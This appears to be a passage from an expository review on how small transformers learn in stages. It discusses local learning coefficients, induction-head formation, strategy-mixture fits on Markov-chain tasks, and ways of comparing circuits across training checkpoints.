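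### Step 6,500: sharper attention and a lower LLC

The previous-token score is the share of its attention that a head at the last position gives to the token just before it. Hoogland and colleagues averaged it over 10,000 sequences of 16 to 64 random tokens. With random tokens, a head can't earn a high score by recognising familiar pairs. The score rose throughout LM3 and LM4 for the two first-layer heads that ended up in the induction circuit, heads 0:1 and 0:4. (The first number gives the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero.)

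Some first-layer heads had already begun to attend slightly more to the previous token during LM2. For these heads, the measurements favour reweighting at step 6,500, because sharpening an existing preference for the previous position would raise the previous-token score. A researcher could check this by scaling up the attention scores of heads 0:1 and 0:4 at step 6,500 and comparing the resulting attention with their attention at step 8,500.

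Sharper attention doesn't explain why the estimated LLC fell by 1.57. The fall is small. At the sampling temperature Hoogland and colleagues used, perturbing the parameters raised the loss by about 0.07 nats less at the end of LM3 than at the start. They suggest that an interaction between heads may be the cause, but leave the question to future work. Theories of staged learning don't do much to explain the fall, since they mostly describe networks that become more complex.

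The one-layer model's LLC also fell before a noticeable bump in the loss, although that model has no second layer in which to build an induction circuit. If the LLC fell for the same reason in both models, the reason can't be the connection between a previous-token head and an induction head. The falling LLC in LM3 therefore suggests that some part of the network became simpler, alongside the apparent reweighting of the previous-token heads, but nobody has found the structure that disappeared.

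### Step 8,500: matching repeated tokens

To compute the prefix-matching score, Hoogland and colleagues generated 10,000 sequences of 128 random tokens, each with a pair AB in the first half and another A in the second half. They describe the score as the attention a head gives from the second A to the first A. This description fits a head that matches tokens but isn't yet connected to a previous-token head, whereas a finished induction head attends to B. Anyone who reuses the measure should check which position the code records.

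The score rose during LM4 for two second-layer heads, 1:6 and 1:7, but a weaker match may have existed earlier without raising it noticeably. Among 128 positions, a dot product of 1.5 gives the correct position only 3.4 percent of the attention, which would look close to zero on a graph scaled to a finished induction head. Plotting the dot products before the softmax would make a weak match easier to see.

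The in-context learning score compares the loss late and early in a text:

$$\text{in-context learning score} = \text{loss at token 500} - \text{loss at token 50}$$

Hoogland and colleagues averaged the score over 100,000 validation texts. A more negative score means the network benefits more from the additional 450 tokens. The score dropped during LM4, as expected if induction heads had begun to work. But any mechanism that uses distant context lowers it, including one that only recognises the topic, so the drop isn't specific to induction.

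The measurements at step 8,500 best support recombination. The network already had first-layer heads that increasingly attended to the previous token and second-layer heads that read from them. In LM4 it began to use the two together to find repetitions. Reweighting is still possible, because a weak form of this matching may already have existed. A new computation in the stricter sense is also possible, because none of the seven measures tests whether heads 1:6 and 1:7 could already copy the token they attended to.

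### Step 17,000 and the other training runs

The fall in loss after step 17,000 could come from existing mechanisms growing slightly stronger. Reweighting is therefore the default interpretation of LM5, but nobody has shown that nothing else happened. The stage lasts for two thirds of training, and the measures don't capture everything that happens in it.

Hoogland and colleagues compared five training runs with different initial parameters and training batch orders. The LLC curve divided every run into stages LM1 to LM4. In three runs, it also divided LM5 into two stages. The estimates are noisy late in training, so the researchers draw no conclusions from possible subdivisions of LM5 in the main run.

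LM3 appeared in all five runs, so its small fall in the LLC is less likely to be noise. As with the regression transformer, though, the repetition does little to distinguish between the four outcomes, because any of them could recur across runs.

### The complexity of a single head

An LLC for the whole network combines changes in all its heads. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* introduces two narrower versions. The weight-refined LLC varies only one head's weights, and the data-refined LLC uses the loss on a chosen kind of text, such as computer code. Combining them gives a measurement of one head on one kind of text. The estimator works as before, except that the sampler moves only the selected weights and uses only the selected data.

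The heads' LLC curves began alike and then separated. The researchers classified each head by what it did at the end of training, as a previous-token, current-token, induction or multigram head. When they used a clustering algorithm to group the heads by the shape of their LLC curves over training, the groups matched these types.

Second-layer heads that had memorised more multigrams tended to have higher LLCs than heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction or bracket matching. The induction rule thus takes less precision to specify than a long list of memorised sequences, although no such list could replace it. A head's complexity can therefore rise only modestly when the network gains a new computation, and rise a great deal when the head memorises more sequences of a kind it already handled.

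At the end of training, the two induction heads had nearly equal LLCs on ordinary training text, but head 1:6 had a clearly higher LLC on code from GitHub. The researchers inferred that 1:6 had specialised in repetitions common in code. To check this, they ablated each head and found the tokens whose loss rose most. For 1:6, these more often involved punctuation and special characters. The heads also acquired in-context learning at different times, so the formation of induction heads in LM4 was at least two separate developments.

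This specialisation doesn't show that the two heads compute different things, because they could apply the same matching rule to different kinds of tokens.

Like the LLC, the refined estimates have a problem at checkpoints that aren't minima. Using different data can make this worse, because there is no particular reason to expect parameters trained on mixed text to be at a minimum for code alone. The researchers trust the order of the heads more than the exact values.

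### The multigram circuit

Comparing refined LLCs also revealed a circuit that the original seven measures had missed. The researchers reasoned that the two-layer network behaves much like a one-layer network until about LM3. If its layers then began to work together on more complicated multigrams, information about simpler ones might disappear from some heads.

To test this, they trained a one-layer transformer and computed the refined LLC on text it generated. A one-layer network can predict only simple multigrams, so they could use its text to estimate how much information each head held about multigrams. Early in training, the resulting curves resembled those for ordinary training text. The two sets of curves began to diverge around LM3, when the values fell for the multigram heads in the first layer and rose for heads in the second.

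Head 0:7 is an example of such a change. At step 8,500, ablating it harmed the prediction of one set of multigrams. At the end of training, ablating it mostly harmed the prediction of closing brackets, which ablating head 1:5 in the second layer also harmed. The researchers suspected that 0:7 had begun to pass information to 1:5.

They tested this connection with path patching, which changes what one component sends to another without changing what it sends to the rest of the network. They replaced the outputs of the first-layer multigram heads with averages, but only in the input to head 1:5. From about when they expected the heads to change roles, this increased the loss on closing brackets in nested pairs, such as "(a (b) c)". For brackets without nesting, the same change harmed predictions during LM4 but had little effect by the end of training. Composition scores between the first- and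 second-layer multigram heads also began to rise together in LM4.

This is better evidence for recombination than the seven measures provide for the induction circuit. The heads in both layers already predicted multigrams on their own, and path patching shows that one layer came to depend on the other for a harder version of the task. The case is mixed, though, because head 0:7 also stopped doing some of its earlier work.

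The multigram circuit also makes LM4 harder to interpret. Two circuits developed during that stage, so neither the drop in loss nor the 8.62 rise in the LLC can be attributed to induction alone.

The disappearance of simple multigrams from the first layer could help explain the fall in the LLC during LM3. But refined LLCs for separate heads don't add up to the LLC of the whole network, so comparing their sizes can't confirm this explanation. For example, with the loss $(ab-1)^2$, varying either $a$ or $b$ alone gives an LLC of 1/2. Varying both together also gives 1/2, because an increase in one can compensate for a decrease in the other.

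### Susceptibilities and the development of the whole network

*Structural Inference* (2025) introduces a measure that relates each head to individual tokens. Its authors perturb the network's parameters and compare two effects, one on the overall loss and one on the loss for a token $y$ after a context $x$. The susceptibility of a head $C$ is

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\left[\phi_C,\; \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\right]$$

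where $\phi_C$ is the rise in overall loss when only the head's weights vary, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on the token and $L$ is the average loss. Suppose that the perturbations of a head that do the most damage overall are also especially damaging to the prediction of "urs" in a repeated "Dursley". The covariance is then positive and the susceptibility negative, which suggests that the head helps to predict that token. A positive susceptibility suggests that the head works against it.

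Each token in context has 16 susceptibilities, one for each head in the network. The strongest pattern among them distinguished tokens that begin words from tokens that end them. Another pattern separated the heads of the induction circuit from the other heads.

*Embryology of a Language Model* tracks these susceptibilities through training using UMAP, an algorithm that draws a two-dimensional map in which tokens with similar values lie close together. Up to step 900, the map shows little separation between kinds of token. By the end of training, the heads' responses to different tokens had become more varied. A single direction accounted for 98.81 percent of the variation in susceptibilities at step 900 and 95.19 percent at the end, so the share left for all other directions had quadrupled.

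As the induction circuit developed, tokens that complete a repeated pair moved away from the others on the map. This separation grew fastest during LM2 and LM3, before induction heads had fully formed. To avoid counting ordinary bigrams as induction, the researchers included only pairs in which the second token follows the first at most 5 percent of the time in general text. The map's overall development was similar in four training runs.

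Spaces, line breaks and similar tokens also separated from the rest. The researchers call this group the "spacing fin" and link it to a previously unnoticed mechanism for counting such tokens. The fin began to form during LM2 and LM3, and none of the seven original measures would reveal it.

*Patterning* (2026) uses susceptibilities to compare the original network with altered versions, including one with a stunted spacing fin. That version differed from the original most on spacing tokens, but its susceptibilities for numbers, opening brackets and parts of words also changed somewhat. In three other versions, susceptibilities for induction patterns grew at different rates but were similar by the end of training, so a faster rise doesn't imply a stronger final effect. Similar susceptibilities also don't prove that the networks compute induction in the same way, because a susceptibility measures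 how sensitive a prediction is to a head's weights.

### Measures chosen after the fact

Most of the evidence for this sequence is correlational. Previous-token attention rose before prefix matching, and the in-context learning score dropped as prefix matching rose, but a third change could have caused any of these. Ablation and path patching show what a given checkpoint depends on, but researchers have to intervene during training to find out whether one development caused the next, for instance by blocking or clamping part of the circuit.

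Hoogland and colleagues also chose several of their measures because they already knew how an induction circuit works. They identified the circuit's first-layer heads partly by their composition scores, so high scores between those heads and the induction heads late in training don't independently confirm the circuit. The early rise in scores is more informative, but it was measured in heads selected for what they later became. A stricter test would be to pick likely induction heads at step 1,000, using composition scores alone, and then check whether those heads formed the circuit. This would require several new training runs, because a correct guess in one could be luck.

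The later studies are not fully independent either, because the refined LLC and embryology papers share authors with Hoogland and colleagues' paper and examine the same small network. They show that different measures can detect related changes in that network, but they do not show that larger networks develop the same way.

Susceptibilities depend less on knowing the circuit in advance, as the discovery of the spacing fin shows. But the researchers coloured the map by eight token categories they had defined themselves, such as numbers, word endings and induction patterns. A mechanism that handled a few tokens from each category would be easy to overlook, and averaging the susceptibilities within each category could hide it altogether.

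## Fitting behaviour as a mix of strategies

Another approach needs only the network's outputs, whereas the progress measures for the language model required knowing in advance how an induction circuit works. A researcher writes down strategies the network might be following, computes what each would predict, and finds the weighted mix that best reproduces the network's predictions at each checkpoint. This resembles Siegler's account of children using several strategies in changing proportions. A weight that rises from zero suggests that the network now behaves in a way that the other strategies on the list can't reproduce, but it doesn't show whether training built a new mechanism or strengthened an old one.

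### The fitting procedure

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, call their version linear interpolation of algorithms. They write each candidate strategy $a$ as a formula that turns a sequence $x$ into probabilities $p_a(x)$ for the next token. They run the candidates and the checkpoint on the same sequences and choose the weights $w_a$ that minimise

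$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,p_{\text{model}}(x) - \sum_a w_a\, p_a(x)\Big]^2, \qquad w_a \ge 0, \quad \sum_a w_a = 1$$

The weights can't be negative, because otherwise one strategy could cancel another's errors and the mix would be hard to interpret.

The procedure can only divide the weight among the listed strategies. If the network follows a rule that is not on the list, the weights still add up to one, and the mismatch shows up only in the remaining error. A plot of the weights over training should therefore appear beside a plot of the error.

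Nobody can write down all the strategies that might help predict ordinary text. Researchers have mostly used artificial sequences, for which they can calculate the best possible predictions.

### Markov chains in context

A Markov chain is a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer attention-only transformers on sequences of 100 tokens, mostly with two or three possible states. Each sequence came from a new chain with its own random transition probabilities. Memorising a table of transitions was therefore useless, and the network had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence in front of it. Edelman and colleagues compared its predictions with three rules:

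- The uniform rule gives every state the same probability.
- The unigram rule predicts each state as often as it has occurred in the sequence so far.
- The bigram rule looks up earlier occurrences of the current state and counts what followed them.

Unlike prediction from fixed bigram statistics, this rule takes the kind of matching that an induction circuit performs. With $k$ states, the rule gives the move from state $i$ to state $j$ the probability

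$$\frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is how often $j$ has followed $i$ in the sequence and $N_i$ is the number of transitions from $i$. The added 1 and $k$ keep the rule from becoming too confident after a few observations.

Edelman and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the network's predictions and those of each rule throughout training, rather than fitting weights. The network's predictions were closest first to the uniform rule, then to the unigram rule, and finally to the bigram rule. Its loss fell quickly to the level of the unigram rule, improved only slightly for a long time, and then dropped close to the best possible value. Ten runs with different random seeds followed the same course, although the final drop came at different times. When the next token depended on the previous two, the network went through four phases, ending with a trigram rule.

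One-layer transformers never did noticeably better than the unigram rule, even with eight times as much training. In the two-layer network, attention was uniform at first, but by the end the two layers formed an induction circuit. Edelman and colleagues point out that the second layer's attention depends on the first layer's output. The second layer's matrices could therefore have been nearly finished while its attention still looked wrong, in which case the last phase would have been a recombination.

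### Whether the unigram rule delays the bigram rule

Edelman and colleagues changed the training data to find out whether the unigram phase helps or hinders learning. In some of the new chains, all states were equally common in the long run, so the unigram rule did no better than guessing. Networks trained on these chains learned the bigram rule much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain.

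Edelman and colleagues conclude that the unigram solution may delay the bigram one. They are right to be cautious, because the altered data could also have made the bigram rule easier to learn directly. Their calculations suggest that this happens, at least in a simplified model with one matrix for comparing states and one vector that sets how far back each position looks. On the original data, the first training step strengthens the matrix entries that match a state with itself about four times as much as the others. On the altered data, it strengthens only the matching entries, to leading order.

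The simplified model also shows that two strategies can share the same parts, here a matrix and a vector. The model follows the unigram rule if each position attends to its own token and the matrix treats all pairs of states alike. It follows the bigram rule if each position attends to the previous token and the matrix matches only identical states. Training moves the matrix and vector from the first setting to the second. In a fitted mix, the unigram rule would disappear and the bigram rule would appear, even though the model has the same components throughout.

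The first step of training pushes the vector towards each position's own token, which favours the unigram rule. Looking one token back becomes dominant only in the second step, after the matrix has begun to match states. But when Edelman and colleagues trained the simplified model, it spent much less time near the unigram rule than the transformers did, and possibly none. The calculation therefore explains why training first moves towards the unigram rule better than it explains why transformers stay near it for so long.

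### One output with two explanations

A single prediction can't distinguish a mix of two strategies from one half-formed mechanism. Suppose a context of 20 tokens contains states 1 and 2 ten times each and ends in state 1. Nine of the ten 1s are followed by another token, which is state 2 in eight cases. The unigram rule gives state 2 a probability of 10/20, or 0.50. The bigram rule gives it (8 + 1)/(9 + 2), or 0.82. If the network predicts 0.66, an equal mix of the two rules fits perfectly, but a half-formed mechanism could also produce that value.

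Now consider a network with a single induction head that predicts by averaging the states it attends to. Its attention score is $s$ at each position that follows an earlier 1 and zero everywhere else. State 2 occupies eight of the nine positions that follow a 1 and two of the other eleven, so the head gives it the probability

$$\frac{8e^s + 2}{9e^s + 11}$$

This is 0.50 when $s$ is zero, the same as under the unigram rule. It is 0.66 at $s = 0.94$ and approaches 8/9 as $s$ grows. The network never has a separate unigram mechanism. It looks as if it has one because a head that doesn't match anything averages over the whole context.

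Another context can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose it also has 20 tokens and ends in state 1, but state 1 occurs only five times, and state 2 follows one of the first four occurrences.

| Prediction for state 2 | Ten 1s and ten 2s | Five 1s and fifteen 2s |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram rule | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Bigram rule | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| Equal mix of the two rules | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| One head with a match score of 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

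The two explanations differ because the head's sharpness has less effect when there are few positions to match. If $m$ of $n$ positions follow an earlier copy of the current state, the head behaves like a mix in which simple bigram counts have the weight

$$\frac{m(e^s - 1)}{n + m(e^s - 1)}$$

and unigram counts have the rest. At $s = 0.94$, that weight is 0.41 in the balanced context and 0.24 in the other. A researcher who fits one weight to many contexts gets something in between, plus an error that might pass for noise. Fitting the weight separately for common and rare current states would reveal the trend.

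The formula also shows that reweighting alone can change a fitted weight greatly. In the balanced context, raising $s$ from 0.05 to 4 raises the bigram weight from 2 to 96 percent. On a graph of the weights, the bigram strategy would seem to be new.

If the weights are allowed to vary with the context, a mix of the two rules can reproduce this head's outputs exactly. So even with a good fit on many contexts, we can't tell from the outputs alone whether the network contains one mechanism or two.

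### Plateaus at incomplete rules

A list of candidate strategies is more convincing if theory predicts that training should pause at them. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) provides such a prediction. In its task, the previous $n-1$ tokens determine the probabilities for the next token, and these probabilities differ from sequence to sequence. A $k$-gram rule finds earlier places in the sequence where the last $k-1$ tokens were the same and counts what came next. Varre and colleagues call the rule a sub-$n$-gram when $k$ is smaller than $n$, which means it uses too little of the context. In a task with $n = 4$, their network's loss levelled off at the losses of the lower-order rules in turn.

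To explain these plateaus, they calculate how the loss changes when training moves one parameter $\theta_i$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\langle\, p_\theta(x) - p(x),\; \partial_{\theta_i}\log p_\theta(x) \,\big\rangle$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the vector of the network's probabilities, $p(x)$ is the vector of true probabilities, and the angle brackets denote the dot product. The derivative is zero if the network's errors cancel out over all the cases that a change in the parameter affects in the same way.

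In a two-state chain that switches state with probability 0.8 at every step, both states are equally common, so the unigram rule always gives each state a probability of 0.5. The rule's probability for state 2 is 0.3 too low after state 1 and 0.3 too high after state 2. A parameter that raises the probability of state 2 in every context helps in half the cases and does equal harm in the other half, so only a change that depends on the current state would reduce the loss.

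Varre and colleagues prove a general version of this. The gradient is zero if the network predicts as well as possible from the last few tokens, and small parameter changes affect its predictions in a way that depends only on those tokens and on which chain produced the sequence. For each sub-$n$-gram rule, they then construct parameters that make a simplified two-layer transformer carry it out. The gradient at these settings approaches zero as sequence length and parameter magnitudes go to infinity. With finite sequences and parameters it is only small, so the settings are near-stationary.

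This explains why a network can spend so long at an incomplete rule. A fit during a plateau may not reveal whether a bigram circuit has begun to form. A mechanism can grow for a long time before it affects the loss, so the network can fit the unigram rule almost perfectly in either case. The theorem doesn't describe how training leaves such a point, so it is compatible with both a new computation and the growth of an existing one.

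### Attention patterns learned one at a time

Phases like these don't require an induction circuit. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) reports them in single-layer transformers. In the paper's main example, the next token depends on the previous twelve tokens, which are divided into three groups of four. Each group affects the next token through its own matrix, and the nearest group has the strongest influence and the farthest the weakest.

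The network had three attention heads, as many as there were groups. After a short period of training, all three attended mainly to the nearest group and slightly to the middle one. One head then shifted to the middle group while the other two stayed on the nearest. By the end, each head attended to a different group. This division depended on small random differences between the heads at the start. When the heads started out identical, the network learned only the nearest group and stopped improving.

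Yüksel and colleagues tracked these phases by comparing the network's predictions with the true formula cut off after one, two or three groups. They also trained transformers that could see only the last four, eight or twelve tokens and used those as candidates. The full network first came closest to the four-token transformer, then to the eight-token one, and ended up near the twelve-token one. Restricted networks are useful candidates because a researcher doesn't have to write down their rules, but the researcher then has to explain what those networks compute.

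The second phase could be a reweighting, since training might simply have increased the leftover attention to the middle group. But a head also has to convert the tokens it attends to into a prediction, and each group needs a different conversion. Yüksel and colleagues conclude from the outputs that the network learned each attention pattern together with its conversion. If so, the second phase would be a new computation, because increasing the leftover attention early in training would have sent the middle tokens through a conversion learned for the nearest ones. Scaling up the attention at the early checkpoint would test this directly.

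The number of phases also depended on the data. When all three groups were equally important, the network learned one group and then the other two together, so there were two phases instead of three. Smaller training sets led to fewer phases. A stage boundary can therefore disappear even when the network ends up with the same abilities.

### Four algorithms and a strategy that fades

Memorisation was useless with the chains Edelman and colleagues used. Park and colleagues made it useful by drawing all training sequences from a fixed set of between 4 and 2,048 chains, each with ten states. A network can then do well either by estimating transition probabilities from the sequence or by identifying which known chain produced it and using that chain's stored probabilities. Either approach can count single states or transitions, which gives four candidate algorithms.

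| | Counts states | Counts transitions |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses only the current sequence** | Unigram inference | Bigram inference |
| **Looks up chains from training** | Unigram retrieval | Bigram retrieval |

Bigram retrieval gives the best predictions for the training chains. Bigram inference is slightly worse on those chains, but it works as well on chains the network has never seen as it does on the training chains.

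A two-layer transformer trained on 64 chains began with unigram inference and then switched to bigram inference. After about 1,000 steps, bigram retrieval slowly replaced it. The loss on familiar chains fell throughout, while predictions for unfamiliar chains first improved and then got worse. In 2023, Aaditya Singh and colleagues reported that in-context learning also faded in other tasks and called it transient.

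Park and colleagues fitted the weights using only familiar chains. The same weights then predicted how the network's performance on unfamiliar chains would rise and fall. This is good evidence that the weights describe how the network generalises, because a mix that merely matched the network on the sequences used for fitting would not be expected to predict its performance on unfamiliar ones.

Park and colleagues also ran two tests that didn't involve fitting. The first shuffled a sequence, which destroys its transitions but keeps the number of times each state occurs, so it should worsen predictions only if the network counts transitions. The second tested for retrieval by giving the network sequences from a new chain and checking whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to an equal number of random ones. The two tests divided the training conditions into roughly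 the same four regions as the fitted weights did.

The weights can be ambiguous when candidate strategies make similar predictions. Park and colleagues also tried a retrieval rule that identifies a known chain and predicts each state at that chain's average rate. With many training chains, some known chain matches almost any set of state frequencies, so this rule gives nearly the same answers as unigram inference. Its weight was small and overlapped with the weight of unigram inference. If two strategies made identical predictions, any division of the weight between them would fit equally well. A researcher should therefore check how much the candidates' predictions differ before interpreting a change in their weights.

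Park and colleagues also looked for the training chains inside the network. They compared these chains with the next-token probabilities that each neuron in the last MLP layer would produce. They found neurons that encoded particular transitions when bigram retrieval dominated, but not during the earlier bigram-inference phase. This suggests that bigram retrieval relied on information the network hadn't stored in that form before. The evidence is preliminary, since a search through single neurons would miss information spread over many of them.

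When a strategy's weight falls to zero, the network may still use parts of that strategy's mechanism. Both bigram algorithms depend on which transitions have occurred in the sequence, so a network could keep the attention heads that gather this information and change only what later components do with it. Bigram retrieval also needs stored chains, as unigram retrieval does. In one run with a different position encoding, the network relied on unigram retrieval long before either bigram algorithm appeared. Bigram retrieval could then have arisen later by combining the stored chains with transition counts. The strategy weights fitted to the network's outputs would look the same if training had instead rebuilt everything from scratch.

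### Predicting the mix from loss and complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) asks why a network would learn a strategy that generalises and later give it up. In one of the paper's three tasks, each sequence consists of coloured balls drawn from one of $D$ urns. A memorising predictor works out which known urn the balls came from. A generalising predictor estimates the colour proportions from the balls it has seen, without using the known urns. The other two tasks, regression and classification, have similar pairs of predictors.

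Wurgaft and colleagues model the network's output as a weighted average of the two. After $N$ training steps, the weight of the memorising predictor is $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$, with

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K^{\beta}$$

$\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. $\Delta K^{\beta}$ is a penalty for its greater complexity, estimated by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fitted to the network's predictions. Early in training, the penalty outweighs the advantage in loss, so the generalising predictor dominates. The advantage in loss counts for more as training continues, until the memorising predictor dominates.

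The two predictors have equal weight when

$$N^* = \left(\frac{\Delta K^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.5, doubling the complexity penalty makes the change come four times as late. Halving the advantage in loss as well makes it come 16 times as late. Adding urns tends to raise the penalty, because there is more to memorise, and to shrink the advantage, because memorising helps less. Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed that the time of the change grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

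The formula fits very well given that it has only three free constants. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted these constants to checkpoints from 11 training runs in each setting, and the formula then also predicted outputs under conditions left out of the fit. For regression, it accounted for 97 percent of the variance on average. According to Wurgaft and colleagues, Carroll and colleagues (2025) derived a similar formula for regression from singular learning theory, the theory behind the LLC. Carroll and colleagues' measure of complexity depends on the network's architecture, and they tested their formula only qualitatively.

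In this account, every change is a reweighting, as it is in the sceptic's list of mechanisms with a strength of zero. If $\eta$ is −6, the memorising predictor has a weight of 0.25 percent, even if the network has hardly begun to store the urns. The formula forecasts when behaviour will change without requiring either mechanism to exist beforehand. Wurgaft and colleagues aim to explain behaviour without using the network's parameters, and they leave out the earliest part of training, when simpler predictors fit better.

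They also use a simpler measure, the relative distance, which places the network on a scale from 0 for the generalising predictor to 1 for the memorising one. A value of 0.5 can mean an equal mix of the two, but a network that resembles neither gets the same value if it is equally far from both. They also report the absolute distances, which rule out this misreading.

### Weights close to zero

The fit averages probabilities, whereas the mechanisms in a transformer add to its logits, so a mechanism can have a measurable effect and still get a tiny weight. In the earlier example with random pairs, the weak induction head lowered the loss by 0.46 nats but raised the probability of the right token only from 0.0002 to about 0.0003. If the candidates are a uniform strategy that gives every token the same probability and a copying strategy that gives the right token 0.9, the fitted weight of the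 copying strategy is about 0.013 percent, which would be indistinguishable from zero on a graph.

In a fit to the language model of Hoogland and colleagues at step 8,500, a copying weight near zero wouldn't rule out a weak induction head. Minimising the log loss of the mix instead of the squared error would make the fit more sensitive to small probabilities, but measuring the model's loss on repeated random pairs directly would be simpler.

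A clearly positive weight on random pairs at step 8,500 would be more informative. But even that wouldn't show that the same heads were responsible at step 17,000, because other heads could have replaced them in between.

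## Comparing circuits and features across checkpoints

Heads replace one another during training, even when the behaviour they produce stays the same. Researchers comparing two checkpoints therefore have to find out both which components matter at each one and what those components do.

### The same algorithm in different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. In the main task, the models had to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" instead of "John". In the 160-million-parameter model at the end of training, induction heads responded to the repeated name, a second group of heads passed this information on, and name-mover heads used it to attend to the other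 name and copy it.

One attention head began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, but the model's performance remained stable. Another head, which predicted the next item in sequences such as the days of the week, lost that behaviour late in training, just as a head in the last layer began to show it more strongly.

Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads by measuring how much each step depended on the expected type of head. They divided the effect of ablating those heads by the total effect of ablating everything that could have influenced the same step. The heads that produced the final answer accounted for more than 70 percent of the total effect, and those in the other steps generally accounted for more than half. These shares did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed function.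 The results were similar in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

The removal test described earlier can give a misleading result when different heads perform the same computation before and after the boundary. Removing the later circuit's heads then harms only the later checkpoint, as it would if the computation were new. The researcher has to find the circuit separately at each checkpoint and compare the heads' roles.

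Tigges and colleagues applied their measures only after every type of head had appeared in the circuit, so their results show that an algorithm can persist once it has formed, but not how it formed. They also studied only one family of models on simple tasks, and they think the results might differ on harder tasks.

Choosing heads by their final role can also hide earlier contributors. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studies how models use context to interpret ambiguous nouns, and reports heads that mattered early in training and then lost influence. For induction, however, the final circuit is recognisable early. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that, in three models with about a billion parameters each, a test on random tokens reached 67 percent recall of the circuit after 0.3 to 2 percent of training.

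### Amplifying a component at the earlier checkpoint

Amplification uses only the earlier checkpoint's parameters. In the small language model of Hoogland and colleagues, the obvious candidates for amplification are heads 1:6 and 1:7 at step 8,500. A researcher would search for the best scaling of their attention scores and outputs, then compare the improvement on new random pairs with the improvement from the same search at step 0.

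Attention weights can partly indicate whether sharpening a head will work. Sharpening multiplies all the head's attention scores by the same factor, which always reduces the attention to any position that receives less than an equal share. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) traces a head in a 160-million-parameter model backwards from the end of training. At the final checkpoint, the head gives 93 percent of its attention to the second mention of a word. It gave that position 4.7 percent at step 512, 0.9 percent at step 2,000 and 85 percent at step 3,000. In any prompt shorter than 111 tokens, 0.9 percent is less than an equal share, so sharpening the head at step 2,000 would reduce its attention to the second mention.

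This doesn't rule out a weak match, because many heads put most of their attention on the first token when they are otherwise inactive. Suppose a head gives the first token a score of 4, the correct match 1.5 and the other 98 positions 0. The correct match gets 2.9 percent of the attention. Multiplying all the scores by four reduces this to 0.005 percent, because nearly all the attention goes to the first token. If the first token is excluded, the same multiplication gives the correct match 80 percent of the attention. A researcher should therefore run the test both with and without the first token before concluding that a head has no match to amplify.

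The closest published result comes from models that generate images. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) strengthened or weakened individual concepts, such as the colour blue, in the vector that specifies what to draw. In five training runs, this produced the requested images from about step 6,000, much earlier than ordinary prompts did. Replacing the module that converts prompts into vectors in earlier checkpoints with the one from the final checkpoint worked from about the same step.

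The two results support recombination. The model could already draw the right image, and later training connected the prompt to that ability. A researcher who tested only ordinary prompts would have dated the ability too late. The intervention is also unlikely to have supplied the ability by itself, because it did not work from the first training step.

### Patching from the later checkpoint

Patching inserts activations or weights from the later checkpoint into the earlier one. A large enough patch always reproduces the later checkpoint's behaviour, because replacing every parameter produces the later network. The useful measurement is therefore the size of the smallest patch that reproduces the behaviour.

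The matrix example from the discussion of loss curves, in which $ab^\top$ has to match $uv^\top$, shows how this size can change. For each time, the table compares rescaling the output alone with replacing $a$ by its final value and then rescaling.

| Time | Lowest loss after rescaling | Lowest loss after replacing $a$ and rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| 1.5 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
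| 2 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

At time 0, replacing $a$ barely reduces the loss, since $b$ still points in nearly the wrong direction. By time 1.5, the same transplant leaves a loss of only 0.20. Replacing both vectors gives a loss of zero at every time, but we learn nothing about the earlier network from that.

When researchers transplant part of a later network into an earlier one, the choice of what to transplant matters as much as the amount. Activations contain the results of everything the later network computed up to that point, so transplanting them just before the output can give the earlier network the finished answer. Attention patterns specify only which positions the network attends to. Weights specify a computation, but the earlier network still has to supply suitable inputs and use the result.

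*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares the first checkpoint at which a model could do a task with the checkpoint immediately before it. The experiment ran both on the same prompt and replaced the earlier checkpoint's attention patterns with the later one's, one head at a time. This identified a few important heads in each of three tasks. Replacing the patterns of those heads together was enough to bring out the ability in the earlier checkpoint.

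The rest of the earlier model could therefore already use the information once the heads attended to the right positions. This is evidence against a wholly new computation, but it doesn't distinguish recombination from reweighting, because the correct attention pattern may already have been present weakly. Amplifying the heads' own attention scores at the earlier checkpoint would help tell the two apart.

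The same transplant would test whether heads 1:6 and 1:7 could already copy at step 8,500, which the progress measures left open. At step 17,000, these heads should attend from the second "D" in "Mr Dursley was proud. Mr D" to "urs". If forcing these attention patterns onto the heads at step 8,500 raises the logit of "urs", the heads could already copy. But copying heads are common, and the transplanted pattern already selects the correct token, so the researcher should also give the same pattern to other heads in the layer. If those heads raise the logit just as much, 1:6 and 1:7 were not specially prepared for induction.

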